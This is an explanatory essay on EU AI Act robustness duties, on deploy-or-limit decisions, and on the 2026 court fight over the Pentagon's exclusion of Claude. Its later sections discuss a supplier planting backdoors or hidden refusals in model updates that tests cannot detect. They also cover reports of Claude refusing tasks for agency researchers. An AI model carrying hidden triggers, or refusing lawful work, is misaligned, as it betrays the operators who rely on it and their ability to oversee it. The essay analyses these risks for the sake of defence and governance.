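Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the supplier measured this. A backup or fail-safe plan is one way to make a system robust, but the article doesn't require one.

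If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later versions. For the sorter, these outputs include wrong rankings that end up in radiologists' reports. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs that make the model make mistakes.

The article gives no numbers, so "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One apparent gap is that the article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a supplier is not a third party to its own product, and its engineers may have authorisation to change the model. The later sentence on poisoning doesn't name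 an attacker, so a court could read it more broadly. Other duties in the Act, such as risk management and record-keeping, may also help. Still, insiders and the supplier account for most of the hospital network's high estimate, and Article 15 is least clear about them.

These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review places critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the earlier date would probably apply to the grid system and the later one to the X-ray sorter.

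If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling that model without meeting the rules, unless the design changes significantly. A hospital that buys such a system in 2029 should therefore ask when the first unit was sold and what has changed since.

The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many systems count as high-risk. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that a grid operator describes as a way to save fuel would probably still qualify if a malfunction could cut power to homes and hospitals.

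High-risk systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they fulfil certain conditions in that Act. The Act excludes medical devices, so the sorter's supplier can't use this route. For products such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. Until then, a hospital can't be sure how much of Article 15 its supplier will have to follow, so its contract protects it more dependably.

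### Deploy, limit or hold back

An operator can deploy a system with its full authority if the break-even probability is far above the highest credible estimate, the service could survive the worst result, and someone would be able to notice a manipulation. The X-ray sorter meets these conditions as long as the operator keeps the audit. If all 40 networks used the same model and a simultaneous failure tripled the harm, the sorter's break-even probability would drop from 83% to 28%, which is still high enough.

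Deployment with limits suits a system whose benefit is real but whose possible loss is too large, provided that the limits work independently of the AI. The grid system is such a case. The operator should test the relays before the system goes live and after any change to the equipment. If engineers later find that a manipulator could still cause a loss of 1 billion euros, the break-even probability drops from 4% to 0.4%, and the operator has to decide again.

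A service should hold off on using AI when no affordable limit would reduce the possible loss to one it can survive, or when the limit would cancel out the benefit. Suppose a chemical plant could save 200,000 euros a year by letting a language model decide when to shut down a reactor, but independent protection would cost 300,000 a year. The plant should keep its present shutdown system, which would also follow the agencies' advice against using language models for safety decisions. It should record what would change the decision, such as cheaper protection, because otherwise a temporary refusal tends to become permanent.

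One mistake in these decisions is to let a catastrophe decide the matter merely because someone can imagine it. Anyone can turn a 2-billion-euro blackout into a 200-billion-euro one by adding more failures to the scenario, which lowers the break-even probability from 0.25% to 0.0025%. Hardly any system would meet that threshold, including the one the operator uses now, since a bribed engineer could also cause a blackout. A catastrophe should count only if someone can describe the steps that lead to it and say which existing protections would have to fail. The operator should then apply the same test to the alternative.

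The other error is to treat an unmeasured risk as zero. This usually happens without anyone deciding it, because a business case lists the yearly savings and leaves out the chance of manipulation. For the grid operator, that omission makes full authority look better than limited authority by the full 1 million euros a year. A chance of one in 1,900 would be enough to reverse that choice, and nobody has evidence that the true chance is lower.

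## A disputed case: the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. Officials also argued that the company could secretly change Claude or make it stop working during an operation. Anthropic denied this and challenged the decision in two courts, and each side won once.

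### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the background, most of which neither side disputes. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has had its own version, Claude Gov, which it gets through other companies' platforms. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the department cleared the company to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

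Throughout this time, the terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, weapons that kill without a person in control). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also thought existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

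The department objected that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

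Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws.

### Two accounts of the same model

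The department's reasons are in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic replied in court with sworn statements from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. They disagree on four points:

| Question | The department's memorandum | Anthropic's sworn account |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic interfere during an operation? | It could disable Claude or change its behaviour if it thought its limits had been crossed | It has no access to a deployed model and can't alter it or shut it down |
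| Does a deployed model change over time? | It could get worse as Anthropic introduces new data | It stays as it is until a newly trained model replaces it |
| Could a new version contain hidden changes? | AI is opaque, so a supplier could add weaknesses that are hard to detect | The department and outside cloud companies test every version before approving it |
| Can Anthropic enforce its two limits? | They would give it a veto over operations | They exist only in the contract, and it can't see what the department asks Claude |

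Anthropic's account depends on how it delivers the model. It hands the finished model to the department or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. Claude Gov does include a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't interrupt the model or change what it does.

### Claims that the department dropped

On 17 March Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In another statement a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's true concern. They offered no evidence that Anthropic had such access, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque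 AI model.

The department still claimed that Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behavior before delivery so that the model followed the company's own moral and policy views. That would be hidden manipulation in the full sense, and it is technically possible because whoever trains a model decides what goes into it. Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a deployed model doesn't rebut this claim. The department lost credibility by abandoning a claim it had presented as an urgent danger, but that doesn't make the remaining claim false.

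Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where the company's leaders said the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during a crisis. Still, Anthropic was offering to relax a term of the contract, and the offer gave it no technical means of stopping anything.

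Michael's other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with another software supplier. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

### What the department could test for itself

The department can check how a new version of Claude behaves without relying on Anthropic's account. Its testers and the cloud companies give the model tasks that resemble real ones, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The department also audited the Anthropic technology it already had, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim in court to have found any.

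Judge Lin pointed out that the department had offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. That settled the point in court, where a party can't defeat sworn evidence with a bare assertion. The tests are weaker as technical evidence, because realistic tasks can expose a model that often refuses or gives poor answers but would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model's maker can plant some backdoors that no practical test would find.

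The department therefore had a better argument than the one it made. It could have cited TrojAI, the US intelligence services' own research programme, whose final report calls the security of large language models an unsolved problem. But that argument would support precautions against every company that trains such models, including any that might replace Anthropic, so the department would still have needed a reason to single out one.

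### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation under one of the two laws, passed in 2010, was unlawful. That law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She concluded that Congress had meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify.

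She accepted that a supplier could in theory secretly add something harmful to an update, but said the same was true of many companies that provide the military with computer systems. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that were enough to make a company an adversary, the Secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult.

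The department had also skipped steps that the 2010 law and its own rules require. The Secretary has to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they won't work, but Hegseth merely stated that none were available. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Judge Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked of forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for defensive cyber-security. Lin concluded that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising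 them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The department's lawyers answered part of this by arguing that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the dispute had been about speech. Officials may also keep talking to a supplier they distrust because they have no good substitute yet. Judge Lin thought the record showed two separate efforts, one to reach a deal in private and another to make a public example of the company. Her reading explains the timing well, but it is an inference about what officials were thinking.

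Judge Lin said the department could still choose another supplier through normal purchasing rules, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The government made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. After losing in California, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

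The outcome depended heavily on a few words in the 2018 law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation in this sense requires malice, which Hegseth had not found. The majority disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court considered it enough that Claude could pose a risk, whatever its developer intended.

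Both readings are defensible. The word "maliciously" comes before only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not mean it to apply to the others. But every company that trains a model manipulates it in the everyday sense, so the majority's reading would cover all of them unless it had some other limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that criticises the ruling, asks whether a transport contractor would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

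By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals. According to Steptoe, the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate the terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during fighting, and the court found that fear reasonable.

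These incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and she found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. In the military case, she found only that an executive had "questioned" a use that the company did not object to.

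The two courts also gave the department different amounts of leeway. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. In April the same three judges had already refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. Judge Lin agreed that she owed the government deference on national security, but said it had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

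The courts contradict each other most directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but found that the department acted against the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its speech. The court was also satisfied with the procedure, because the department had promptly given its reasons and let the company respond, and because the matter was urgent, with a war against Iran beginning within days of the dispute. Steptoe reports that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusion that the company had acted without malice.

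### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law requires the same malicious intent as the 2010 law, so Hegseth had used it unlawfully. Under her reading, Anthropic would have won the case. The law would also apply only to suppliers suspected of bad intent, and the department would have to use ordinary purchasing rules to deal with an honest but inconvenient supplier.

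On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 16 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

In the meantime, Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the exclusion under the 2018 law. It is unclear how far that exclusion reaches. To apply it broadly, the department must post a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, and Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not done so.

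### Open limits, refusals and future versions

The two limits at the centre of the dispute were open restrictions rather than hidden manipulation, because Anthropic had put them in its terms and argued about them for months. They could still endanger soldiers by ruling out something the military needs, but the department can find them by reading the contract, without testing the model for tampering.

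Refusals are harder to classify. The terms of use exist only in a contract, but Anthropic also trains Claude to follow certain values, which affects what the model will do. If Claude Gov refused a lawful task during an operation, the cause might be an unplanned side effect of training. It would be hidden manipulation if Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to refuse without telling anyone. The department's tests with realistic tasks should catch many refusals of either kind, and fixing them before deployment matters more than deciding who is to blame.

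The remaining danger is that the supplier plants a change in a future version of the model. This differs from tampering with a deployed model mainly in timing. Someone with access to a running model can wait for an event and switch the model off that morning. A supplier without that access can still target a particular operation, but this is much harder because it has to decide months earlier what the model should do, build a trigger that will activate during the right operation, get the altered model past the department's testers and wait for the department to install it.

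The department also controls when it installs a new version, which Judge Lin treated as a reason there was no emergency. It can keep a version it trusts for as long as that version is good enough. But installing updates less often reduces the risk only if testers use the extra time to test each version more thoroughly. Suppose testing stays the same, and one version in 1,000 contains a planted change that passes the tests and disappears with the next version. With four versions a year, each in use for three months, the department can expect to spend 4 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.012 months a year with a tampered model. With one version a year, it can expect the same, 1 × 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 months.

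It is less clear how much the quarrel itself should raise the estimated chance of tampering. A bitter dispute gives a supplier more motive for sabotage. But a company planning secret sabotage would do better to sign the contract and avoid attention, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If the yearly chance was one in 10,000 before the quarrel, the low estimate for the X-ray supplier, and the quarrel made it ten times as high, it would now be one in 1,000.

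For a model that helps choose targets, even that risk might be too high. An officer who can't accept the worst result would have good grounds to keep Claude out of that role, or to let it act only within limits that other equipment enforces, without having to prove that Anthropic meant harm. This is the strongest case for the department, and it resembles the majority's reading of the 2018 law. It supports the President's order much less, because the order also covered agencies with no national security role, where a wrong answer would usually do far less damage.

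The phase-out period shows how much the department already relied on Claude. Anthropic argued that it made no sense to call a product an unacceptable danger and demand it for another six months. But a gradual withdrawal can be sensible even when the fear is real, because suddenly removing a system that a service depends on may also cause harm. The department would have been in a stronger position if it had arranged a substitute and practised using it before the negotiations failed.

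Switching to a supplier that accepts all lawful uses would remove the two contractual limits. But that supplier would still train every new version of its own model, and the department still could not rule out a hidden change by testing.
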